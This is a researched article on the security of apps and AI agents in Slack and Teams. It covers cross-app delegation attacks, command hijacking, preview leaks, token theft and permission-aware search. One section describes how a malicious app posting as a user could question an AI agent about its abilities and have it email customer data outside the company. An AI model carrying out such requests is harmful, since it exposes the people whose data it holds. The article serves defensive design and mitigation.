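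Slack gives developers limited help in tracking external users. An app has no direct way to list all the channels shared with a particular organization, and it has to combine two fields of a person's record to tell whether that person is external. Slack tells developers to have their apps ask for confirmation before sharing sensitive internal data with a partner, but developers have to build that step themselves.

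In Teams, apps in a shared channel follow the app policy of the tenant that hosts it, and people can add them only from the host team. If Contoso hosts a channel and invites a team from Fabrikam, Contoso decides which apps can read what Fabrikam's employees write there. This is simpler than having two sets of bots in one channel, but Fabrikam's administrators lose control over apps that read their employees' messages.

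According to Microsoft, before anyone joins, administrators at both organizations must set up B2B direct connect, the feature that lets people use a shared channel from their own tenant. That would be a good time for Fabrikam to ask which apps Contoso allows, since those apps will have access to Fabrikam employees' messages from the first day.

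## Attacks between apps in the same workspace

Scopes and channel membership limit what each app can do by itself. But apps in the same workspace can read and answer each other's messages, so a malicious app that lacks permission to do something may be able to get another app to do it.

Chen and colleagues published what appears to be the first security study of this problem. They couldn't inspect the apps' code, so they tested the platforms as a user would, by installing apps and exchanging messages with them. They also wrote malicious apps and tried them in private workspaces with no other members. They never submitted these apps to Slack's or Microsoft's catalog, so the study doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught them. However, they found nothing in the submission guidelines that would clearly rule the attacks out.

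The study assumes that somebody in the workspace has installed the malicious app and approved every permission it requested, and that the platform and all other apps work as designed. The attacker could be an outsider whose app imitates a well-known one, or an insider, such as an administrator who wants to read everyone's private channels and tells them to install a "management" app. In a later article, Chen and colleagues add that an attacker might take over an app the company already trusts.

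### Giving orders in someone else's name

An app that can post as a user, say Priya, can post anywhere she can, including in her direct messages with other apps' bots. A bot that follows Priya's instructions may then follow the app's too. Chen and colleagues call this a delegation attack.

The most alarming example involved the Teams app for Bitbucket, a service that stores source code. The app let developers merge proposed changes into a codebase by typing a command. A malicious app sent this command as the victim, and when Bitbucket's app asked for confirmation, it answered "yes". If the codebase was public, the attacker could also have proposed the change, and so put their own code into the company's software.

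The same attack worked on other apps. MailClark's Slack app sent emails in the victim's name, and Chatlio's passed messages to visitors on the victim's website. Microsoft's Power Automate ran the victim's automated workflows from Teams. Ziri, a Slack app for Twitter, reposted a tweet when the malicious app added an emoji reaction as the victim. The victims didn't have to do anything further or even be online, and the malicious app could delete its messages afterwards.

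The consent page gave users little warning of this. It showed that the malicious app could send messages as the user, but it did not list access to source code or email, because the other apps held that access.

Developers can protect their apps by accepting sensitive instructions only through slash commands or buttons, because neither platform let apps send those commands or click buttons. Slack also lets the receiving app see whether a message came from a person or from an app acting for that person, but Teams didn't, according to Chen and colleagues. However, an app that ignores every message from other apps loses some useful features. Dokkio's Slack app, for example, organizes files that Dropbox's app has shared on people's behalf.

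### Taking over a command or a preview

A malicious app can also intercept requests meant for another app. If two Slack apps register the same slash command, Slack sends it to the one installed most recently. A developer can also rename a command after installation without needing approval. Chen and colleagues built an app that took over `/zoom` and opened meetings from the attacker's Zoom account, while Slack showed the victim as the person who started them.

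Teams didn't let apps register their own commands, but it had a similar problem with link previews. An app could register a web domain and add a card whenever an authorized user posted a link to that domain. If two apps registered the same domain, the newer app's card replaced the older one's. Slack avoided this by showing both cards.

Apps also take over each other's commands by accident. The help page *Slack command conflicts*, from the incident-management company incident.io, warns that its app will take over `/inc` and `/incident` from any app that already uses them. Customers who want the older app to keep its command have to reinstall that app after installing incident.io's.

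### Reading messages without the scope

The third class of attack worked only in Slack. When a person posted a message link in their personal notes conversation, Slack attached the linked message's text as a preview. An app that could read the notes could also read the preview, even if the text came from a private channel and the app didn't have the `groups:history` permission. By posting such links as the person, a malicious app could read the private channels that person belonged to.

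Pins, stars and emoji reactions had a similar flaw. An app with permission to list the messages a person had marked in these ways also received the text of those messages. If the app could also add marks on that person's behalf, it could mark a message and then read it.

This attack is the most serious for administrators who rely on scopes, because those who refused every app that requested `groups:history` would reasonably think private channels were safe.

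### What the counts measure

To estimate how many apps these attacks might involve, Chen and colleagues collected the permissions and features of the apps in both official catalogs. Their Slack figures are from April 2021 and their Teams figures are from November 2021:

| Apps counted | What they might do | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slack apps with a user-level write scope | Give orders as a person | 563 of 2,460 (23%) |
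| Slack apps with at least one read scope | Respond to such orders | 1,493 of 2,460 (61%) |
| Slack apps with slash commands | Take over a command or lose one | 1,266 of 2,460 (51%) |
| Slack apps without `groups:history` but with the permissions for a workaround | Read private channels anyway | 11 of 1,640 (0.7%) |
| Teams apps that accept typed commands | Respond to orders from another app | 427 of 1,304 (33%) |
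| Teams apps with link previews | Replace another app's preview or lose their own | 77 of 1,304 (6%) |

The 61% is a worst case because it includes apps that read messages but never act on them, and apps that already ignore messages from other apps. The 33% for Teams is more informative because those apps do accept typed commands, though some of the commands may be as harmless as "help". Chen and colleagues later wrote that all 427 "will execute actions based on delegated messages", but the count doesn't show this. They describe working attacks on only two Teams apps, Bitbucket's and Power Automate's.

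The figure of 11 apps shows that few published apps happened to have the right permissions, but an attacker can write a new app and request whatever permissions it needs. The working attacks are much stronger evidence than any of these counts because they show that the platforms didn't stop an app from carrying them out.

### Incomplete checks and lost origins

Chen and colleagues trace the attacks to incomplete checks at the conversation level and poor tracking of who created what. For example, a user who lets an app post as them can't limit the app to one channel or stop it from messaging other bots.

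The previews leaked private messages because Slack treated text copied into a preview as part of the new message and no longer checked who could read the original. Slack also doesn't reserve a command for the first app that registers it.

They propose several repairs:

- The platforms could split the permission to post as a person into one for messages to people and another for messages to apps.
- Slack could check the origin of a preview before giving its text to an app.
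- Both platforms could tell apps whether a person or another app performed an action. Slack did this for messages but not for emoji reactions.
- Apps could ask a person to click a button before they do anything sensitive.
- When two commands have the same name, Slack could refuse the newer one, ask the user which app they meant, or let them rename one.

Splitting the permission looks like the best tradeoff, because many apps that post as a person have no reason to message other bots. Confirmation would stop more of the attacks, but people would soon tire of it, and Chen and colleagues call constant confirmation "user-hostile". They describe all of these as temporary fixes and think preventing new attacks would require a redesign.

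Similar flaws exist outside messaging. Wan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Scope*, studied add-ons for Google Workspace and Microsoft OneDrive, which also check both an add-on's scopes and the user's own access to a file. They didn't test Slack or Teams. The rule such systems are supposed to enforce is:

```
P(add-on) ⊆ P(authorized) ∩ P(user)
```

Here *P(add-on)* is what the add-on can do, *P(authorized)* is what the user has allowed it to do, and *P(user)* is what the user may do. If Priya can view a spreadsheet but not edit it, an add-on she installs shouldn't be able to edit it, even if she approved a scope for editing spreadsheets.

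Wan and colleagues wrote a program that called the platforms' functions under different user roles, and found 41 calls that succeeded when they should have failed. Some let an add-on see data that an administrator had hidden or interfere with who had access to a shared file. Add-ons on both platforms could exceed their scopes and the user's own role. Google's could also change other people's roles, which OneDrive doesn't let add-ons do. These 41 cases are firmer evidence than permission counts because they come from running the functions, but they don't show how many published add-ons misuse these functions.

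### Access after removal

Removing a malicious app may not be enough to stop an attack. Chen and colleagues found that a Slack app could schedule a message as a person, and that Slack would still send it after the app's removal because it didn't check whether the app still had permission when the message was due. The message could then trigger another app.

The problem was worse in Teams. Removing an app took away its bot's abilities but left its delegated permissions in Microsoft Graph, which are tied to the user's Microsoft account rather than to Teams. The app could keep sending messages as that user indefinitely, without scheduling them in advance.

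Administrators still have to revoke those permissions separately in Entra, according to Microsoft's *Grant and manage consent to Teams app permissions*. This is awkward even for developers who want their apps to give up permissions when a user uninstalls them. Whitwill (2025) asked how to do this in a forum question, *Recommended approach for revoking permissions on uninstall (delegated permissions)*. Whitwill understood that the app would need another permission, to manage permission grants, and that requesting it would make an administrator's approval more likely to be necessary.

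### The vendors' reply

Slack and Microsoft both confirmed that the attacks worked, but told Chen and colleagues that they weren't security vulnerabilities under the companies' definitions. The companies' reasons were that a workspace is a trusted environment, that the attacker has to trick somebody into installing an app, and that administrators are responsible for managing installations. According to Chen and colleagues, Slack did acknowledge the unauthorized reading of messages as an issue. UC Today's *Vulnerabilities Uncovered in Teams and Slack* took Slack's public response to mean that companies are safe only if their administrators stick to an approved list of apps.

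An app that can post as a user can do a lot of damage without involving another app. A company that reviews every installation blocks the easiest way for a malicious app to get in. Microsoft has also tightened what users can approve by default.

An approval process depends on accurate information, but these attacks make an app's permissions look narrower than they are. An administrator who approves a command called `/foo` can't know that the developer will later rename it `/zoom`. UC Today quoted Yue Gao, one of the researchers, as saying that administrators "are even worse off than Slack". Companies also create private channels because they don't trust every colleague with everything, so it's odd to treat the whole workspace as trusted.

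The weakest part of the reply is its assumption that an attacker has to trick someone at the company. In 2025, thieves broke into Salesloft, whose Drift product runs AI chatbots on company websites. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that the intruders had access to its development platform between March and June and stole customers' OAuth tokens. From August 8 to 18, they took data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

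On August 20, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens for that connection. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the notice didn't mention stolen tokens, and reported that the thieves also had valid tokens for Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and other services. On August 28, Google researchers updated *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) to advise customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer who followed only Salesloft's first instructions would probably have left the Slack token working for at least another week.

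The reported data thefts show how an attacker can get a trusted app's access without fooling its customers, whose administrators had approved a legitimate company's product. The data came mainly from Salesforce, so the thefts aren't evidence that anyone read Slack messages or used one Slack app to trigger another.

### What has been fixed

Slack and Microsoft have left at least two of the weaknesses in place, and there is no public record of a fix for the most serious one:

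| Weakness found in 2021 | Later evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The newest Slack app takes over a shared command | Unchanged in October 2026 |
| Slack's link previews reveal private messages | Slack acknowledged the issue but hasn't announced a fix |
| Starring a Slack message reveals its text | Slack replaced stars with a feature called Later in 2023, but hasn't retired the developer methods for stars |
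| Delegated permissions outlast an app's removal from Teams | Administrators still revoke them separately |

Slack lets several apps use the same slash command name by design. *Implementing slash commands* tells developers this and advises them to pick a distinctive name. That may prevent accidental clashes, but it doesn't stop an attacker from deliberately choosing the same name.

There is little evidence on whether Slack has fixed the link preview flaw. Slack's *Developer changelog* records a change to link previews in May 2023, but it affected only their labels. No title among Slack's later announcements, through February 2026, mentions a fix. Companies often repair security flaws without announcing it, so Slack may well have fixed this one. An administrator who needs to know can ask Slack.

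### When the other app is an agent

In July 2026, Slack described people mentioning agents such as `@claude` and `@codex` in their direct messages, as they would a colleague. Such an agent is a more useful target for a delegation attack than the apps in the 2021 tests. Bitbucket's app responded to a few fixed commands, so an attacker had to find out what they were and could do only what they allowed. Because an agent accepts any request in plain language, an attacker can use the malicious app to ask it what it can do. If it can search a customer database and send email, the attacker can then have it find the largest customers and email their details to an outside address.

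In this attack, the agent receives a real instruction from the account of a person it is supposed to obey, whereas in prompt injection it mistakes text it reads for an instruction. Training a model to ignore commands hidden in documents therefore wouldn't help much. On Enterprise plans, administrators can limit who may use an app, but the malicious app would probably get past that restriction too, because it posts as a permitted user.

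The agent's developer has better options. The software around the model can check Slack's record of who sent each message and discard messages from other apps before the model sees them. This is more reliable than telling the model to be suspicious, but it would also prevent agents from handing work to each other. To keep that ability, the developer could instead require the user to click a button before the agent sends, changes or deletes data. A typed "yes" isn't enough, as Bitbucket's app showed. Questions about confidential data need the same protection, because a malicious app that can read the victim's direct messages could ask the agent a question and read the answer.

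Agents can also trigger other apps by accident. Slack says its MCP server, which lets outside agents work in Slack, has tools for adding emoji reactions and creating conversations on behalf of a user. Suppose Priya asks an agent to put a check mark on every message her team has dealt with, and another app treats a check mark from Priya as approval to release new software. The agent would then approve a release by mistake. In the 2021 tests, Slack didn't tell apps whether a reaction came from a person or from software acting for them, so the release app might be unable to detect the mistake. The app's developer would do better to collect approvals with a button.

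## How language-model agents search with a user's permissions

People ask agents questions whose answers could be almost anywhere. Priya might ask why the company dropped a supplier two years ago, and the answer might be in a single message in one of several thousand channels. A bot can read only the channels it belongs to, and nobody knows in advance which ones will hold the answer.

To work around this, developers can get the bot into as many channels as possible, copy the company's messages into their own searchable index, or have the platform run each search with the permissions of the person asking.

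The first approach needs no new technology. In 2026 Glean, whose search tool covers many of a company's applications, replaced its Slack app. Glean says the old app invites the new bot to all of the old app's channels, usually within two hours. But the developer's code has to stop people outside a channel from seeing its messages, and the bot can't read direct messages between two people.

### How a copied access list goes stale

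An outside index lets the developer rank results in its own way, combine them with documents from other services, and analyze years of messages without waiting for a user to ask a question. But to respect private channels, the developer also has to copy each channel's member list into the index and check it at every search.

That copy is only as good as its last update. Suppose a tool copies new messages every 15 minutes but copies member lists once a night. Ana and Cy are the only members of the private channel #reorg:

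| Time | In Slack | In the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, June 8, 2026, 2:00 | Members are Ana and Cy | The tool copies the list: Ana, Cy |
| 10:00 | Ana removes Cy and adds Dee | The list still says Ana, Cy |
| 11:00 | Ana tells Dee that Cy's team will be split up | The tool copies the message by 11:15 |
| 14:00 | Slack would refuse to show Cy the message | Cy asks about the team's future and gets Ana's message |
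| Tuesday, June 9, 2:00 | Members are Ana and Dee | The tool copies the new list: Ana, Dee |

If Dee runs the same search on Monday afternoon, she finds nothing, even though she is allowed to read the message. Copying more often shortens the time that the tool's copy is out of date. The tool can also listen for the events Slack sends when somebody joins or leaves a channel, but if its server misses one, the copy stays wrong until the next full update.

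### A live search, step by step

Slack's alternative is the Real-time Search API, which Slack released in February 2026. It searches Slack's own data when somebody asks a question, so there's no second member list to maintain. If Priya sends her question about the supplier to an agent in a direct message, the search goes as Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes:

1. Slack sends the app an event containing Priya's message. In a channel, she would have to mention the agent by name.
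2. The event includes an action token, a string the app needs for the search.
3. The app calls `assistant.search.context` with its bot token, the action token and a query.
4. Slack searches on Priya's behalf and returns the messages its permissions allow, at most 20 at a time. Each comes with a link, and the app can also request a few messages from before and after it.
5. The app passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer.

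The request in the third step looks like this:

```
POST /api/assistant.search.context
Authorization: Bearer xoxb-...

{
  "query": "Why did we drop the Berlin supplier?",
  "action_token": "12345.98765.abcd2358fdea",
  "channel_types": ["public_channel"]
}
```

The bot token identifies the app, but hundreds of people may use it. Slack presumably uses the action token to determine whose access to apply. Slack requires an action token for every search with a bot token, so an app that has only a bot token can't start searching until somebody messages it.

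This widens what a bot token can reach. With `channels:history`, the agent could read only the public channels its bot had joined, but with `search:read.public` it can search every public channel open to Priya, including ones that neither she nor the bot has joined. An administrator who judges the agent's reach by its channel list will underestimate what the agent can search.

### Separate scopes for private conversations

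The scopes that replaced `search:read` each cover one type of content:

| Scope | What the app can search | Token it works with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `search:read.public` (required) | Messages in public channels | Bot or user |
| `search:read.private` | Messages in private channels | User |
| `search:read.mpim` | Group direct messages | User |
| `search:read.im` | Direct messages | User |
| `search:read.files` | Files, in the types of conversation the other scopes cover | Bot or user |
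| `search:read.users` | The workspace's members | Bot or user |

An app therefore needs a user token to search private conversations and to run any search that starts outside Slack, such as on a project management website.

Before an agent can search private content, an administrator has to approve the relevant scope for the app, and each person then has to consent for their own conversations. If the administrator approves only `search:read.public` and `search:read.im`, Priya can let the agent search her direct messages but not her private channels. Slack's *search:read.private scope* says users can revoke this consent later.

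Searches with a user token don't need an action token, so Slack relies on its rules and rate limits to keep them tied to users' questions. It forbids apps from scraping unrelated data. Slack's *assistant.search.context method* gives a limit of ten searches a minute per user, with some allowance for bursts. At 20 results per search, a thief with Priya's token could collect 200 messages a minute, though Slack says sustained use at that rate will also hit a daily limit.

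The results also depend on where the user asks. In a public channel, the API returns only public content, even if the user has consented to more. In a private channel or group direct message, it also returns messages from that conversation. In a Slack Connect channel, it searches only that channel. Guests can't use apps with these AI features.

### Finding the right message

Permission to read a message doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. Slack can search by meaning, but only in workspaces whose plan includes its AI search, and only if the query looks like a question. "What is the status of project Koho?" qualifies, while "project Koho status" gets a keyword search. Keyword search matches "plan" with "planning" but doesn't match "revenue" with "profit". An agent that gets no results can't easily tell whether the information doesn't exist, is in a channel the person can't read,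 or is worded differently from the query, so it is safer for the agent to say it found nothing than to say the discussion never happened.

An agent may also need more context than a search result provides. In one of Slack's examples, a user asks where a conversation with Jason about reporting left off. The app finds two Jasons and asks which one the user means. It then searches the previous day's messages and fetches the whole thread with `conversations.replies`.

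Fetching the thread requires a history scope as well as a search scope. When an app uses a user token to make these extra requests to supplement a search, Slack limits it to five requests a minute, with 100 messages each. The app can still fetch 500 messages a minute, more than the search itself returns. Administrators who think of an agent as a search tool should check whether it also requests history scopes, which let it read entire conversations.

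### Glean's move to live search

Glean used to index its customers' Slack messages and now relies mainly on live search. Glean's *Slack Real Time Search (RTS)* says the new connector fetches messages for each query, processes them in memory and doesn't add them to an index. The connector still copies lists of users, channels and memberships. Because Slack selects the messages to return, an outdated list should do much less harm than in Cy's case.

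The connector may request up to 22 user scopes and 22 bot scopes, depending on which features the customer turns on. These include permission to post and all four history scopes on both tokens. Live search avoids the need for a copied archive, but the app can still have very broad access.

Glean's customers lost some features in the move. Each person has to authorize the app, and until they do, their searches typically return only results from public channels. If Slack's rate limit blocks a search, Glean displays an error so that people don't think the search found nothing. Glean also paused automatic summaries of long threads, because the new app can't follow every public channel, and paused its digests over concerns about rate limits.

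Live search is least suited to features that run without anybody asking a question, as both paused features do. A weekly digest has to read the whole week's messages, and no search query will reliably return all of them. For a narrow job like that, adding a bot to one channel is still the better design.

### Data protection or protection from competitors

Glean had little choice about moving to the search API. Slack announced the API on May 29, 2025, along with new developer terms and the much lower rate limit for unreviewed commercial apps. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025), Glean and other applications could no longer store Slack data long term. Glean can now index a customer's messages only if Slack has granted a documented exception.

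National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarizes the terms of Slack, which Salesforce owns, as banning bulk exports, permanent copies and the use of Slack data in language models. The description of the language-model ban is too broad, since Slack built the search API to supply messages to language models. Slack does forbid developers to train models on those messages.

The article also warned that customers would have to redesign language models built on their own Slack archives. In October, Slack (2025) said its section on distribution had always applied only to apps distributed outside the customer's organization. It also added wording on temporary caching and legally required storage.

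Slack also changed its plans for the rate limit. An earlier version of its announcement, Slack (2025), would have applied the limit to existing installations from September 2, 2025. Slack then postponed that date to March 3, 2026, and later exempted existing installations altogether. Glean still treated March 3 as a deadline, and its *Upgrade to Slack RTS* says Glean stopped using Slack's Discovery interface that day.

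Slack defends the restrictions as data protection, arguing in *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) that bulk copies can expose sensitive information and undermine controls such as private channel membership. The #reorg example shows how this can happen. A vendor that keeps no archive can't lose one in a breach, but it still has to store its customers' tokens, and the Salesloft thieves got their data by stealing tokens. Slack's own search takes the same approach to other companies' services, which Slack says it queries live without storing their data in its database.

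Critics think Slack is protecting its own products. McLaughlin and Palazzolo, in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, reported that the block applied even when customers had permitted access. Glean told its customers that the change would hamper their ability to use their data with their chosen AI platform. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) called the change the opening shot in a battle over business data. Its writer runs a software company that unifies customers' data, so neither this view nor Glean's is neutral.

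The change also affected the search company Elastic. In *Supporting private channels and direct messages documents from slack*, a thread on an Elastic forum, kenseii asked about indexing private Slack conversations. The person who replied said there was no plan to add this, citing Slack's new terms and rate limits, and said to expect live search tools instead.

The critics have a good case on at least two points. A rival's tool can search by meaning only if the customer's Slack plan includes Slack's own AI search. And customers' internal apps can still fetch up to 1,000 messages per request, so Slack evidently accepts bulk copying when no outside vendor is involved. Competition was already a concern in Slack's terms (Slack, 2022), which prohibited using its interfaces to "replicate or compete with the Services".

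The two explanations are compatible. Slowing down apps that nobody has reviewed is easier to justify than stopping a reviewed vendor from keeping an index that the customer wants. Stale permissions are a real drawback of such an index, but a customer that accepts them could reasonably expect to decide for itself whether the vendor keeps one.

### The Slack MCP server

Slack released the search API for developers who write their own requests and, at the same time, an MCP server for agents that choose their own tools. An outside agent, such as Claude or Perplexity, connects to Slack through this server. The external MCP servers that administrators review work in the other direction, connecting a Slack app to an outside service.

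The server acts with the token of the person who connected the agent, so no bot has to join a channel. Slack lists the scopes that the user token needs for each tool, including these:

| What the agent does | Scopes on the user's token |
| --- | --- |
| Search messages | The `search:read` scopes for each type of conversation |
| Read a channel or thread | The four history scopes |
| Send or schedule a message | `chat:write` |
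| Create a public or private channel | `channels:write` or `groups:write` |
| Create or edit a canvas (a shared document in Slack) | `canvases:read` and `canvases:write` |
| Upload a file | `files:write` |

The agent can retrieve a channel's complete history as well as search results. With every scope in the table, it could do much of what an employee does in Slack. A company that only wants the agent to answer questions can leave out the writing scopes. A drafting tool lets the user check a message before sending it.

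Only Marketplace apps and a company's internal apps may connect to Slack's MCP server. Each must use a fixed app ID, so administrators can approve it through the usual process and Slack can link its requests to that app. Administrators can review MCP activity in the audit logs. Slack says companies on its Enterprise+ plan can use Okta, a sign-in service, to manage employees' access to the server in Claude.

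Slack warns people to think carefully before connecting other MCP servers to the same agent. Slack's permissions control what the agent can retrieve from Slack, but not what it then does with that text through a tool on someone else's server.

### Telling the agent what is on screen

In July 2026, Slack's *Agent context has landed* (2026) announced a feature that gives an agent the channel, direct message, thread, canvas or list a user has open when they message the agent. Someone looking at a long thread can then type "summarize this" without explaining what "this" is.

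An app that subscribes to the new event also hears about changes before Priya asks anything. Slack's *app_context_changed event* covers changes that happen while the app is visible, and the important part of its sample looks like this:

```
"context": {
  "entities": [
    {
      "type": "slack#/types/channel_id",
      "value": "C01234ABDCE",
      "team_id": "T0ABCDE6543"
    }
  ]
}
```

Slack lists the most relevant items first. The sample contains a channel's ID but none of its messages, so the agent still needs a token with permission to read them. The feature can make a request more precise, and it may let an agent fetch one thread instead of searching the whole workspace.

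It also gives the developer new information about which channels people open and in what order. A manager's activity could reveal something about an upcoming reorganization even if the developer never reads a message. Administrators reviewing an agent should ask whether it stores these events, because a scope list won't show that.

### Keeping channels away from AI

Slack says its own AI features, like its search API, use only what a member can access at the time of the request. Some companies want to exclude certain channels from these features, such as a channel for legal advice, even for people who belong to them.

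Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases and lists* explains how Enterprise+ customers can stop Slack's AI from using selected content in search answers, canvases and Slackbot's responses. An administrator can restrict a channel from its settings, and the person who created a canvas or list can restrict it. The setting restricts only reading, so members can still have Slackbot post in a restricted channel.

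Slack describes this setting in terms of its own AI features and doesn't mention agents from other companies, so it may not stop Claude from reading a restricted channel through the MCP server with a member's token. Until an administrator confirms by testing that it does, it's safer to withhold the private search and history scopes from outside agents, although this also keeps them out of every other private channel.

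### Copilot and files shared too widely

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Teams, Outlook and the Office programs, searches with the user's permissions. When a user asks a question, it searches the company's files, email and chats and gives the language model only content that the user could open. Microsoft keeps the search index in the same service as the files and their permissions, so Copilot doesn't have to rely on a member list copied from another company's service.

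Developers can use the same system through Microsoft's Copilot Retrieval API. An agent sends a question and receives relevant passages from Microsoft 365 files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The API requires delegated permissions, so the agent gets only passages the signed-in user is allowed to read.

Companies can also use connectors to import outside content, such as support tickets, into Microsoft's index. An imported item can have its own access list, and if the connector doesn't update that list promptly, the same problem occurs as in #reorg.

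A more common problem arises when every permission check works correctly. Suppose somebody in finance saved a salary spreadsheet on a SharePoint site and gave access to "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains all employees. For years, nobody outside finance opened it because they didn't know it was there. Then Priya asks Copilot what project managers at the company earn. Copilot finds the spreadsheet, confirms that she may read it, and tells her.

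Administrators call this oversharing. Priya already had access to the file and could have found it with an ordinary search, but she would have had to look for it. Copilot searches everything she can open, even when she asks about something else. Many companies had been relying, without realizing it, on such files being hard to find.

Granting a group of all employees access to a file makes it appear in everyone's search results and Copilot answers. A link that works for anyone in the organization normally does this only for people who have opened it. An administrator preparing for Copilot should therefore look for sites open to all-employee groups before checking individual links.

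Because correcting years of permissions takes time, administrators can temporarily hide a SharePoint site from Copilot and organization-wide search without changing who may open its files. An employee who shouldn't have access to a salary spreadsheet but does could still open it if she had its address, so someone in finance has to remove her access.

Slack has a similar problem with public channels. A team that created a public channel in 2019 to discuss a difficult customer may have assumed that nobody else would read it. With `search:read.public`, an agent can quote those messages to any full member of the workspace who asks about that customer. Making the channel private would prevent this, but its members may have forgotten that it exists.

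## Answers in shared channels and instructions hidden in messages

When Copilot tells Priya what is in a salary spreadsheet, only she sees the answer, and she could already open the file. If an agent gives the same answer in a channel, everyone there can read it, including people who can't open the spreadsheet.

Suppose somebody at the small company with five conversations has added its agent to #launch. Ana asks there, "Can Dee's team handle support calls after the launch?" The agent searches with Ana's access and finds a message in the private channel #reorg, whose only members are Ana and Cy. It replies in #launch that Dee's team will merge with Cy's in September. Dee and the others in #launch learn about the merger from that reply.

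Slack has no reason to refuse either of the agent's requests:

| Request | Scope check | Membership check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read #reorg with Ana's user token | The token has `groups:history` | Ana is in #reorg |
| Post in #launch with the bot token | The token has `chat:write` | The bot is in #launch |

Between the two requests, the message passes through the developer's server and a language model, where Slack can't track it. The post contains newly written text, with nothing to show that it came from #reorg. Slack checks each request separately for whether one identity may do one thing in one place, but whether Dee should learn about the merger depends on both requests together.

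*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer's agent that reveals salaries when it answers questions in a chat channel. OAuth has no standard way to determine which permissions everyone in a channel shares.

### What every reader can see

The strict solution is that an answer may draw only on conversations that all of its readers can open. Let *R(u)* be the conversations that person *u* can read, and let *A(d)* be everyone who can read the place *d* where the answer will appear. The agent may use the intersection of the readers' access sets:

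```
usable(d) = R(u1) ∩ R(u2) ∩ ... ∩ R(un),   where A(d) = {u1, ..., un}
```

#launch is a public channel, so *A(d)* is the whole company. Ana can read all five conversations. Ben can read only #general, #launch and #hiring, which rules out #reorg and Ana's direct messages with Dee. Cy isn't in #hiring, so that is ruled out too. Dee can read both remaining channels, #general and #launch, so the agent may use those.

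| Where the answer appears | Who can read it | What it may draw on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| #general or #launch | Ana, Ben, Cy, Dee | #general, #launch |
| #hiring | Ana, Ben | #general, #launch, #hiring |
| #reorg | Ana, Cy | #general, #launch, #reorg |
| A new group message between Ana, Ben and Cy | Ana, Ben, Cy | #general, #launch and the group message itself |
| Ana's direct messages with the agent | Ana | All five, and that conversation |

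A conversation *c* is usable in *d* exactly when everyone who can read *d* can also read *c* (*A(d)* ⊆ *A(c)*). A developer can check this with one comparison of two member lists for each source, without assembling every reader's full access set.

The rule covers everything an answer draws on, including what it doesn't quote. An agent could avoid mentioning the merger and still advise Ana not to train Dee's team on the new support system, and Dee might guess why. It's therefore much safer to remove #reorg messages from the search results before the language model sees them than to check the finished answer for hints.

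Slack's live search comes close to this by narrowing its results based on where someone asks. In the example, it would return the same sets as the table. But an agent that searches with Ana's user token doesn't have to send an action token, so Slack may have no indication that the answer is going to #launch.

### What the rule costs

Suppose a contractor joins #launch as a guest and can't open any other channel. The strict rule now lets the agent use only #launch. Slack's search appears to be looser. If an employee asks a question in #launch, the search can return messages from other public channels, and the contractor can read the agent's reply.

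An agent that uses only documents every channel member can open tends to have fewer available in larger channels. If each of 200 members has an independent 99% chance of having access to a file, the chance that all of them do is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 500 members it's below 1%. Real permissions aren't independent, because companies usually grant access by team or department, so members of a single department's channel are more likely to all have access than this calculation suggests. In a company-wide channel, the agent can use little beyond what the company already shows to everyone.

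The rule also doesn't account for people who join later. Say Ana and Ben are also the only members of a private channel called #budget. The agent may use #budget to answer a question in #hiring, because both can open it. A week later Eve joins #hiring, scrolls up, and reads figures from a channel she isn't in. Slack's search avoids this by returning only public content and content from the current private conversation, which Eve can read in full once she joins.

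Readers may also see more than the answer. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, adds a link to its results that opens a full record of the work, including every tool call. Anyone in the channel can open it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. The record might therefore show sensitive tool output that the agent left out of its answer. Deleting the data is also awkward because Anthropic and Slack hold separate copies. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle*, deleting the data on Anthropic's side leaves the messages in Slack.

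### Private replies, previews and labels

Most products try to make the agent more useful than the strict rule allows, and one way is to answer privately. Slack's *Agent design* advises developers to make agents "audience-aware" in channels and to send private information only through direct messages, private channels or ephemeral messages, which appear in a channel but are visible to one person. The advice about private channels is too loose, since Ben is in the private channel #hiring but shouldn't learn about #reorg.

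Glean has a stricter version. When its Public Mode is on, replies visible to a whole thread use only content that is public or searchable by everyone in the organization. A user can click "Find more information" to get a private reply that includes restricted sources. This restriction is close to what the intersection rule would require in a company-wide channel, but Glean also applies it in small channels, where the intersection rule would allow more content.

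Other agent makers check the permissions of the person asking and handle the audience separately. The agent from Alation, a data catalog company, uses each person's permissions. Alation's *Security and permissions* says that others in a channel can see the answers in Public mode and advises people to use direct messages for anything private. Leena AI, which makes assistants for employees, sends personal answers, such as someone's pay band, to that person's direct messages and leaves a short note in the channel. It promises that private data will never appear in a public channel, but its *Group Chat Agent for Slack* says answers from company documents follow the asking employee's permissions, as they would in a direct message. A manager who asks about a managers-only document might therefore get the answer in front of the whole team, unless the agent recognizes the question as sensitive.

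Another approach is to let the asker decide whether to share an answer. In Teams group chats, Copilot can show its answer first to the person who asked, who approves or rejects it. Microsoft says this review is needed because the answer may include information that others in the chat don't have permission to see. Windows Report's *Microsoft Teams Now Lets You Add Copilot to Group Chats* says the preview appears when an answer relies on data that not everyone can access, so Copilot apparently compares permissions before showing it. Copilot also previews answers that may draw on its personal memory of the asker.

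A preview lets Ana read the answer before it is shared, as she would before forwarding a message. She may not know who is in the channel, though, or where the agent found each fact. If she rejects the answer, the whole chat sees a notice that Copilot couldn't share a response, which could make people curious. Frequent previews would also tire people, as Slack warns about confirmations in general.

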